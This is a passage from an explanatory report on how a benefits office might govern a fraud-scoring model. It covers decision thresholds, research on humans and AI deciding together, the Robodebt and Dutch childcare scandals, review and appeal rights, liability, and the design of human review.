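The 40% threshold matters only when a review is impossible or very expensive. At 40%, suspending and paying each cost €1,200 on average, so a review is worth up to that much. If a review cost more, the middle band would disappear and the office would return to a single threshold.

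Some unflagged claims may also belong in the middle band. Their average chance of being faulty is 0.63%, but suppose 1,000 of them have a 5% chance. Reviewing those would cost €40,000 and prevent €150,000 of losses. The average for the other 18,000 would then be about 0.4%, and the office could keep paying them without review.

The office would gain very little from suspending claims in the top band without review. It would save at most the €40 cost of a review per claim, and only €20 on a claim with a 99% chance of being faulty. If 100 claims a year scored above 98%, banning automatic suspensions would cost the office less than €4,000 a year. The law may also forbid such suspensions, so the office has good reason to leave them out of the permission.

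All this assumes that the office can pay for as many reviews as it needs, but it currently has time for only 333. If reviewing one claim means paying an average flagged claim unread, the office gives up the €840 it could have saved by reviewing that other claim. With r at €840, the middle band narrows to 28–58%, and the office would suspend some payments unread even though up to 42% of those suspensions would be wrong. The missing reviews would cost only about €27,000, so the office should pay for them before it adjusts the bands to fit a staff shortage.

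### Who sets the costs

The bands move when the costs change, as these variations on the benefits office show.

| Change | Pay unread below | Suspend unread above | Threshold without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 98% | 40% |
| A wrongful suspension costs €8,000 because claimants lose their homes | 1.3% | 99.5% | 73% |
| The office counts only €200 of the harm from a wrongful suspension | 1.3% | 80% | 6% |
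| A missed faulty claim costs €500 because the office recovers most of the money | 8% | 98% | 80% |
| A review costs €200 because it requires a home visit | 6.7% | 90% | 40% |

The third row shows how much depends on whose losses count. If the office ignored most of the harm to claimants, it would use the same model and data to suspend payments without reading the claims, even when as many as one in five of those claims was sound.

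Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe strict judges as accepting more unnecessary detentions to prevent crime, and lenient judges as accepting more crime to avoid unnecessary detentions. If an organisation does not write down how much weight it gives each kind of error, each reviewer will apply her own weighting, and the outcome will depend on who reviews the case.

Whoever answers publicly for the benefit should set the costs, after hearing from claimants and the staff who handle appeals. The head of claims sets the threshold in the benefits office, and can calculate it and the bands from those figures. She should not set the costs herself, because a savings target would give her a motive to underestimate the harm to claimants. The developer should not set them either, because it doesn't bear them, and neither should the data manager, who is responsible for the scores' accuracy. If the office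 publishes the figures, a claimant can at least challenge the €2,000.

### Whether people and systems do better together

The middle band assumes that a person adds something to the system. The evidence for this is discouraging on average, though the average hides a useful pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

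The result depended on which that was. When people were better alone, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over their own performance. When the AI was better alone, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

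Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most deployers use this arrangement.

Most of those experiments predate current generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative systems and shows a similar pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that dividing the work was the cause.

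AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the systems studied are probably older than those now on sale. More capable systems won't necessarily close the gap, and the combination could fall further behind if the AI improves faster than people's ability to spot its mistakes.

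Groups that combine people and AI systems can also be more accurate than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did better because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which cancelled out. The best results came from combining several people with several systems. These results may not apply to a single reviewer who sees the AI's output first, because automation bias can lead the reviewer to accept its mistakes.

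Despite these averages, the benefits office may still have reason to keep its reviewers, because a reviewer who can ask for payslips can get information that the model lacks. In many laboratory studies of criminal risk scores, by contrast, participants saw only the information that the algorithm used. The research gives the office a reason to test the model alone, reviewers alone and the two together in its own trial. If it didn't test the model alone, it could find that the combination does better than unaided reviewers and wrongly conclude that the combination is best.

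### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 real bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges departed from 18% of the recommendations, including about 12% of those for release and more than half of those for detention.

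A judge might depart from the algorithm because she wants to release more people, which is a difference in values, or because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have offended or missed court if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the differences between strict and lenient judges.

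On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so counting overrides would not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

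A randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions made with and without a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because the assessment recommended cash bail too often.

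The two studies used different algorithms and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin trial tested complete recommendations from a formula that combined the risk scores with other factors, including the county's tolerance for misconduct. A formula can rank people well and still be too harsh if it gives too little weight to the harm of unnecessary bail. The Wisconsin result may therefore reflect poorly chosen weights as much as poor predictions.

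In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, taking away most judges' power to override the algorithm would probably have reduced misconduct. But it would also have made the algorithm's output the decision, with the legal consequences described earlier. A benefits office can let reviewers override its model and ask them to name the fact behind each override. For example, "The payslip shows the missing wages" gives a fact the model lacked, while "She seemed evasive on the phone" is closer to the impressions that misled the weaker judges.

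### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

A permission that lasts a year can't respond if the system deteriorates after a month. Dixon's 2026 proposal, mentioned earlier for separating evidence from recommendations, would adjust the AI's authority continuously. It assumes that the organisation has another, independently validated way of reaching a recommendation, and blends the two:

action taken = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

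The value α sets how far the organisation follows the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). To choose α, the method assigns probabilities to hidden conditions, such as whether a financial market is calm or turbulent. It updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the AI's new evidence for that condition and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. It then calculates Belief-at-Risk, a measure that rises when these beliefs are uncertain, have shifted abruptly or imply large losses. A higher Belief-at-Risk penalises delegation more heavily and so tends to lower α.

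One weakness of Dixon's method is that the AI supplies much of the evidence used to decide how far to trust it. Suppose calm and turbulent markets start out equally likely and would cause equal losses. Dixon's formula gives a Belief-at-Risk of 0.99 times the expected loss if the AI puts the chance of a calm market at 60%, but only 0.43 times if the AI puts it at 95%, whether or not the AI is right. Dixon proves that changing the AI's reported confidence alone does not affect its authority, but the proof assumes that the AI's evidence stays the same. An overconfident system would probably exaggerate both its confidence and its evidence. The method also tracks the AI's past reliability, which could correct the problem once enough outcomes are known.

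Under another theorem, the AI's authority increases or stays the same as its evidence improves. The theorem assumes that better evidence makes delegating more to the AI more valuable, which is most of what an organisation would want to find out.

Dixon tested the method on simulated markets and on historical market data with stored AI outputs. In simulations where the AI failed, following it blindly lost 2.5% a year, while the adjusted method gained 5.6%. With a perfect AI, the method gained 6.1% a year, compared with 8.9% for following the AI alone. The method therefore protected against AI failure but reduced returns when the AI was right. It also scored higher than five simpler rules in three of four simulated conditions, although the score measured the objective it was designed to maximise. Ranked by investment performance, it tied on average with a simple rule based on the AI's confidence.

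The historical test was less favourable. When the AI was reliable, the method's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. In a separate test, Dixon improved the AI's evidence step by step. The AI's share of authority rose from 26% to 76%, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was checking how authority moved, not looking for a profitable strategy, but an organisation would want better evidence to lead to better results.

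The method also suits investments better than benefit claims. An office cannot sensibly suspend 40% of a claim the way a fund can put 40% of its money where the AI suggests. The fund also sees market returns every day, whereas the office learns whether a claim was faulty only if someone examines it.

A much simpler form of updating would work there. Suppose the office reviews 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims and finds six faulty, a rate of 0.6%. The next quarter it reviews 250 more and finds eight faulty, or 3.2%. Together the samples give 14 in 1,250, or 1.1%, which is still below the 1.3% limit for paying claims unread. If the office gives the older claims half as much weight, the rate is 11 in 750, or 1.5%, and it should stop paying claims unread. The weighted rate is the better guide here, because a jump to 3.2% is very unlikely to be chance. The office therefore also needs to name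 who decides how quickly old evidence loses weight.

New evidence should be able to reduce a system's authority automatically, but any increase should need the owner's approval. Permission to rely on the output should also have an expiry date, after which the output may only inform the decision until someone retests it. A new model version, a change in the benefit rules or a new data source should end the permission early. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, three years after the company released a better one. An expiry date would have required each of them to retest the old model or stop relying on it.

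## Planning for errors: who is harmed, who acts and who pays

A model that passes every local test will still be wrong about some claims, so the decision record needs a plan for each type of error. The office should write these plans before the first error occurs, because afterwards the people who decide how thoroughly to investigate may be the ones who would have to admit the mistake.

### Seven questions for each type of error

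The benefits office can wrongly suspend a sound claim or wrongly pay a faulty one. It might answer the same seven questions for each.

| Question | A sound claim is suspended | A faulty claim is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | The claimant and anyone who depends on her | The public budget, and sometimes the claimant, who may have to repay a larger sum later |
| How does the error come to light? | She appeals, or staff recheck a sample of suspensions | Staff review a sample of unflagged claims |
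| How long does that take? | A week if the sample catches it, months if the office waits for an appeal | Up to three months with a quarterly sample, possibly forever without one |
| Can the office undo it? | It can pay the arrears but cannot reverse an eviction | Partly, by recovering the money |
| Who corrects it? | Appeals officer | Claims reviewer |
| Who pays? | The office, including her bank charges and late fees | The office, for whatever it cannot recover |
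| What stops the system? | The duty manager halts suspensions if two out of ten rechecked cases were wrong | The head of claims ends unread payments if the estimated fault rate passes 1.3% |

The last row needs a number because "serious concerns" would leave the duty manager arguing about whether they were serious enough. The row on payment needs detail too, because if the office pays only the arrears, the claimant still has to pay the bank charges and late fees.

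One cause can also produce many errors. The employer who reports wages late probably has other workers on benefits, and restoring one claimant's payment does nothing for them. After each successful appeal, the data manager should search for other claims with the same mismatch.

### Errors that nobody reports

People rarely report that the office has paid their faulty claims, since they gain from the mistake or do not know about it. Even people whose claims are wrongly suspended complain less than an office might expect, because some assume that the computer is right and others find work or give up. If one in ten complains, 60 wrongful suspensions a month produce six complaints. These could easily look like unrelated slips if several members of staff handle them.

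Wrongful refusals are also hard to detect, because the outcome that would show whether a refusal was right often never happens. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender rejects everyone whom its model gives more than a 20% chance of defaulting. If only 5% of one group of these applicants would have defaulted, the lender won't find out, because it never lent to them. Its repayment records cover only the people it accepted, so the model can look accurate, and a new model trained on the same records may repeat the mistake.

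A lender can learn more by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it will lose money on some of them. Researchers can sometimes use differences between strict and lenient decision-makers instead, as in the study of bail judges.

The benefits office can check its decisions more easily than the lender can, because payslips for a past month exist whether or not it paid the claim, but someone has to look at them. If a claimant gives up without sending her payslips, the office may record her claim as correctly stopped and later train a new model on that record.

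### What late detection costs

If the reviewers start accepting every flag, the office will suspend 60 sound claims a month. If it finds out after three months, it will have harmed 180 people at a cost of €360,000, compared with about 28 people and €55,000 if it finds out after two weeks.

The real difference is probably larger, because the flat €2,000 ignores how long each person goes without money. If every payment stays stopped until the office discovers the problem, the people affected go without money for half the detection period on average. If detection takes three months, 180 people lose about 8,200 days of benefit in total, compared with about 190 days for 28 people if it takes two weeks. Taking 6.5 times as long to detect the problem therefore causes more than 40 times as many days without money.

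Rechecking five suspended claims a week could find this error quickly, and it costs €200 and takes under four hours. If reviewers are accepting every flag, the chance that all five claims are faulty is less than one in 500, so the first week's recheck would almost certainly reveal the problem. Each week of delay in finding it costs about €28,000.

Detecting an error early helps only if somebody acts on it promptly. If an office finds an error after two weeks and then spends eleven more discussing it, the error goes uncorrected for thirteen weeks.

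### Robodebt

Australian government lawyers identified the fault in the Robodebt scheme before it began, but the scheme still ran for more than four years. The fullest official account is the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these figures with the earnings people had declared and asked them to explain any mismatch. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be years old, the system could divide their annual income by 26 and treat the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

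Averaging works only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging would show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so the system would calculate a debt she did not owe.

The system matched data, did a division and sent letters, all without machine learning. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a lead and could ask an employer for payslips. The new process left that work to the person accused of owing money. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

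Several people could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal still indicated that the law did not need to change, and the commission found that Cabinet had been misled. Either department could have raised the legal problem again at any time.

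Warnings continued after the launch. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about the wrong debts she was seeing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, but the commission found that officials misled his office about the legal advice. Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the individuals concerned and did not appeal them to a higher body. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people could not easily rely on them. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

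In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It agreed to cancel or refund the debts and to pay A$112 million in a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Before that last payment, the commission had put the scheme's costs at about A$971 million and its savings at about A$406 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

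### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal did involve machine learning, but people applied the rule that did the most financial damage.

The Netherlands pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire year's allowance. Suppose she received €12,000 and her share was €1,500, but she had receipts for only €1,400. She had to repay the full €12,000 because she was €100 short. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the tax authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

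The authority also treated groups of parents as suspects. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected fraud at the childminding agency they used in Eindhoven. It did not first establish whether each family had done anything wrong. Officials could label a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross negligence, which denied the parent an ordinary payment plan.

A machine-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator judged this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the responsible ministry €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

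A fairer model would have spread the checks differently, but a parent with a missing receipt could still have lost her whole allowance. A proportionate rule would not have stopped the biased model from discriminating, but most of the families it selected would have lost far less. An organisation that audited only the model would have missed the all-or-nothing rule.

Officials did not heed warnings in this case either. The National Ombudsman reported on 232 of the Eindhoven families in 2017 and recommended compensation. Months earlier, Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, had advised that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, which became public only in 2020.

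That December, a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The committee criticised ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such a strict law and the courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021.

Redress cost far more than planned. The government set aside about €500 million in early 2020 and later offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2024 it expected the total to exceed €7 billion. Staff had to reconstruct tens of thousands of cases, some more than ten years old, and many families had also lost homes, jobs or businesses.

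In both countries, the people who correctly warned about the system had no power to stop it, and those with that power did not have to answer them. The benefits office can guard against this by sending any legal objection, and any appeal decision that rejects its method, to the duty manager as well as the head of claims. If the head of claims has not answered in writing within five working days, new suspensions should stop.

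### Rights to notice, correction and appeal

The law covers individual challenges more fully than the duty to stop a faulty system. A person's rights depend on the tests described earlier. In Britain and California, these rights apply when no person was sufficiently involved in the decision, and in Colorado, they apply when the system's output influenced it.

| | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
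| Notice | Information about the decision | Detailed notice before use | General notice before use, and details within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Ways to challenge | Comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards, with exceptions | Correct the data and ask for human review |
| Time limits | Generally one month, or three for complex requests | 45 days for access, extendable to 90, and 15 business days to act on an opt-out | 15 days to give more information, 10 to confirm a review request and 45 to finish the review |

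Britain's Article 22C sets no deadline, so the UK column shows the general limit for requests about personal data. Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

California requires the business to give notice before or when it collects the data. The notice must explain what role the output and any human will play and how the business would decide if the person opted out, according to Zweifel-Keegan. People can also ask afterwards what the output was and how the business used it. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. It does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess whether an applicant can do a job, as long as the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected job applicants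 may therefore be able to get an explanation but not have the decision reconsidered.

Colorado's general notice can be a prominent public posting, so the notice after an adverse decision matters more. Its usefulness depends on how specific the reasons are. An August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have barred vague references to "internal standards" and required deployers to disclose any risk score behind the decision. If information was missing, the deployer would have had to state in the notice what it needed. Under those terms, the claimant with the late wages would have learned that a payslip could settle her case. The state has since revised the draft, but any benefits office could adopt that practice.

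Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment she filed on the rules, that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can investigate and challenge it. Robodebt supports her argument, because many people could not see that averaging had produced their debt and so did not know what to dispute.

The Colorado General Assembly made the right to correction apply only to facts. The claimant could correct the month in which her wages appear, but not the 30% score calculated from them. To have the decision itself reconsidered, she would need the human review, which the deployer has to offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Deployers can also withhold explanations that would compromise a fraud-prevention programme required by law.

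Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. The August draft contained a similar ban, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The ban makes sense if a second system would read the same faulty wage record and reach the same answer.

Even if a deployer meets every deadline, a claimant who receives notice on day 30 and asks for a review the same day may not have a result until day 75. The rights in the table do not by themselves keep her payments going in the meantime, but other law may. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The benefits office's own rule that payment continues until a reviewer acts gives similar protection if the reviewer looks at the evidence.

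In Colorado, a deployer that misses a deadline may avoid a penalty by correcting the failure within the 60 days allowed, though the attorney general need not allow that time for knowing or repeated violations. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need less than one extra half-time employee.

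### Who may be liable

People harmed by a decision will usually seek redress from the deployer first, because it made the decision and they know its name. Under the GDPR, they can claim compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of the regulation, including an unlawful automated decision. The deployer is not excused because it used somebody else's software.

The developer may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many US employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

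Workday argued that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to the software, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted this with a tool that simply applies an employer's criteria. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

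If courts adopt this reasoning, a developer's liability will depend partly on how its customers use the system. A score looks more like a tool when recruiters check it carefully, and more like a delegated decision when employers use it to reject applicants without human review.

Colorado's act holds the developer and the deployer each responsible for their share of the fault for unlawful discrimination. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If a developer sold the benefits office a model for choosing claims to review, and the office used it to suspend payments, the office would probably be to blame. But if the developer had set up the "suspend payment" screen itself, it would find it much harder to avoid liability.

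Failing to test a system can also weaken a defence. According to the law firm Seyfarth, California Civil Rights Council rules in force since October 2025 make bias testing, or its absence, relevant to employment discrimination claims.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer may have to compensate people injured by a defective system even if the developer was not negligent. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

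The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss on its own. A patient harmed by a defective diagnostic system might have a claim, but a benefits claimant who lost only two months of payments would not. She would need to rely on benefits law, data protection law or a claim against the office.

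### What a contract can shift

A contract between a developer and a deployer can settle which of them pays, but the claimant is not a party to it and can still pursue whichever of them the law makes liable. The Product Liability Directive bars a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, and a public body can't contract out of its duty to decide lawfully.

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. Colorado voids indemnities that protect a developer or deployer from the consequences of its own unlawful discrimination, although either can still buy insurance. The law makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system for a purpose that was not intended or agreed. The contract's description of permitted uses can therefore matter more than the indemnity. That description should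 match the permission that the deployer has written for itself.

Caps on liability can also leave the deployer with most of the loss. Suppose the benefits office pays €100,000 a year for its model and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. A fault in an update causes 180 wrongful suspensions before anyone notices. Even if the developer accepts full responsibility, the office recovers at most €100,000 of its €360,000 loss. If the office had found the fault after two weeks, the loss would have been €55,000, which is below the cap.

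Some of the most useful terms therefore concern time and information. The office needs advance notice of updates, access to the scores and inputs for each disputed claim, and the developer's help in finding everyone affected by a fault. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about significant updates "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update has changed people's scores, but the contract can require notice beforehand. It should also let the office switch the system off without a penalty, since a minimum monthly charge would give the duty manager a reason to hesitate.

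## Designing a human review that can change the outcome

The benefits office's reviewers have 250 hours a year for 1,000 flags that would take 750 hours to review in full. They can spend 15 minutes on each flag, or review 333 in full and leave 667 unread.

### Where the hours go

The office's options differ widely in cost. The figures below cover only reviews and mistakes on flagged claims, since the 120 faulty claims the model misses cost the same under every option. They assume that a full review is always right, and that a 15-minute review catches 60% of the wrong flags but releases 10% of the faulty claims. They also assume that the 333 highest-scoring claims include 150 of the 280 faulty ones.

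| Arrangement | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff and review all 1,000 flags in full | 750 | €40,000 |
| Review the 333 highest scores in full, pay the rest | 250 | €403,000 |
| Review a random 333 in full, pay the rest | 250 | €573,000 |
| Give every flag 15 minutes | 250 | €673,000 |
| Ignore the model and pay every claim | 0 | €840,000 |
| Review a random 333 in full, suspend the rest | 250 | €973,000 |

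More staff is by far the best option. If the office can't get more staff, the rule that nobody loses a payment without a review matters most, because an office that suspends claims nobody has reviewed would do better to switch the model off. The rule limits the damage but doesn't give reviewers more time.

The office could also raise the threshold until the model flags only 333 claims. That takes the same work as reviewing the 333 highest scores, because the same claims are reviewed. But the other 667 can then no longer be told apart from the rest of the unflagged claims, and nobody has to answer for the 130 faulty ones. It is better to keep the 667 on a list of flagged claims that the office chose not to review.

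*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that, for AI in public services, which flags reach a reviewer matters as much as who the reviewer is. Reviewing the highest-scoring claims first does not always save the most money per hour. If unreviewed claims get paid and each faulty one loses €3,000, reviewing a claim with a 60% chance of being faulty saves €1,800 on average. But if it takes three hours to establish whether two people live as a couple, that is €600 an hour. Reviewing a claim with a 30% chance of being faulty saves only €900 on average, but if a payslip can settle it in 20 minutes, that is €2,700 an hour.

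### How good the review must be

Let d be the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and m the share of faulty claims that they release by mistake. If every flag gets a full review, the flagged claims cost the office:

(1 − d) × €1,440,000 + m × €840,000 + €40,000

The first term is the 720 sound claims at €2,000 each, the second is the 280 faulty claims at €3,000 each, and the third is the reviewers' time. Ignoring the model costs €840,000. The model therefore pays for itself only if:

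d > 44.4% + 58.3% × m

To break even, reviewers who never release a faulty claim must catch about 44% of the wrong flags. If they also release 10% of the faulty claims, they must catch 50%, and if they release half of them, 74%. Releasing claims at random never breaks even, however many are released, because it raises the share of wrong flags caught and the share of faulty claims released equally. If reviewers approve every flag, the office spends €640,000 a year more than it would with no model.

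Break-even is a low standard, since it only makes the model as good as having no model. To match full review of a random third, 15-minute reviews would have to catch 61% of the wrong flags without releasing any faulty claims. That may be difficult, since the experienced breast-screening readers described earlier cleared only 39% of the healthy cases that their system had wrongly marked. Reading mammograms differs from reading payslips, but the result is a reason not to assume that an experienced person will catch most errors.

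### Judging before seeing the output

One way to raise d is to prompt reviewers to think before they accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these prompts, called cognitive forcing functions, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion, in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

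| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them. It didn't raise accuracy overall, which implies that participants also rejected some good suggestions. They also found the forcing designs more complex to use. This trade-off would suit the benefits office better than it suited the meal task, because the office's flags are wrong 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the AI's suggestions in the meal task.

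Professionals gained less from judging first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, and eight of them had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing its findings. Those eight agreed with 65% of the AI's flags, compared with 71% for the others, and did not take measurably longer. However, they changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's, so they made little use of it. Their overall accuracy was 90%, against 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. On findings where radiologists rarely disagree, those who judged first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

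*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance most when time was short, which is also when it slowed people down. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Under time pressure, those who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per case and followed 59% of the AI's bad recommendations, while those who answered first took 55 seconds and followed 44%. Accuracy was similar, and the differences in speed and over-reliance were not significant without time pressure. If answering first lengthened the office's full reviews by the same third, reviewers would finish about 250 instead of 333, and the faulty claims among the other 83 would cost about €70,000. The real delay would probably be smaller, since a full review consists mostly of reading documents and making calls.

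Other results are worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three measures meant to make people think before accepting the AI's recommendations failed to reduce the bias those recommendations caused, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging a case before seeing the AI's view doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who diagnosed first and then saw the AI's evidence converged strongly on its view. Six doctors who used the AI throughout agreed with it less and were no less accurate. The groups were small and only one included junior doctors, so the difference may come from the people rather than the order of work.

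If a reviewer at the benefits office receives only flagged claims, she knows the model flagged each one before she opens the file, even if the screen hides the score. To judge a claim before learning the model's result, she needs some unflagged claims in her pile. The office can mix in the ones it already samples, without telling her which they are. Before the score appears, she can record what she finds in the wage records and which document would settle the case.

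### What the screen shows

The evidence that AI explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that neither an explanation nor a displayed confidence level significantly changed how a person and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. In their 2026 analysis of generative AI, they found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself, though the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

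This may be partly due to what the explanation lets a person check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that made checking easier. People reviewing court cases had to decide whether the papers met certain requirements, such as showing an agreement to the debt, and the assistant cited the passages relevant to each one. Accuracy rose by 6%, and the time per requirement fell by more than 25%.

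A flag with the explanation "no wages recorded for March, €900 declared" and a link to both records is more useful to a benefits reviewer than one labelled "irregular income: high risk". If the added detail cut the time for a full review by a quarter, reviewers could check 444 flags in 250 hours, up from 333.

Showing the model's uncertainty is popular, but when Buçinca and colleagues added a line stating how confident the AI was, it made no significant difference. This may be because people don't know how to combine a probability with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas more information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent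 of their own evidence. A benefits reviewer would make the second mistake if she counted the gap in the wage record and the 30% score as two separate reasons for suspicion, when the score is high because of the gap.

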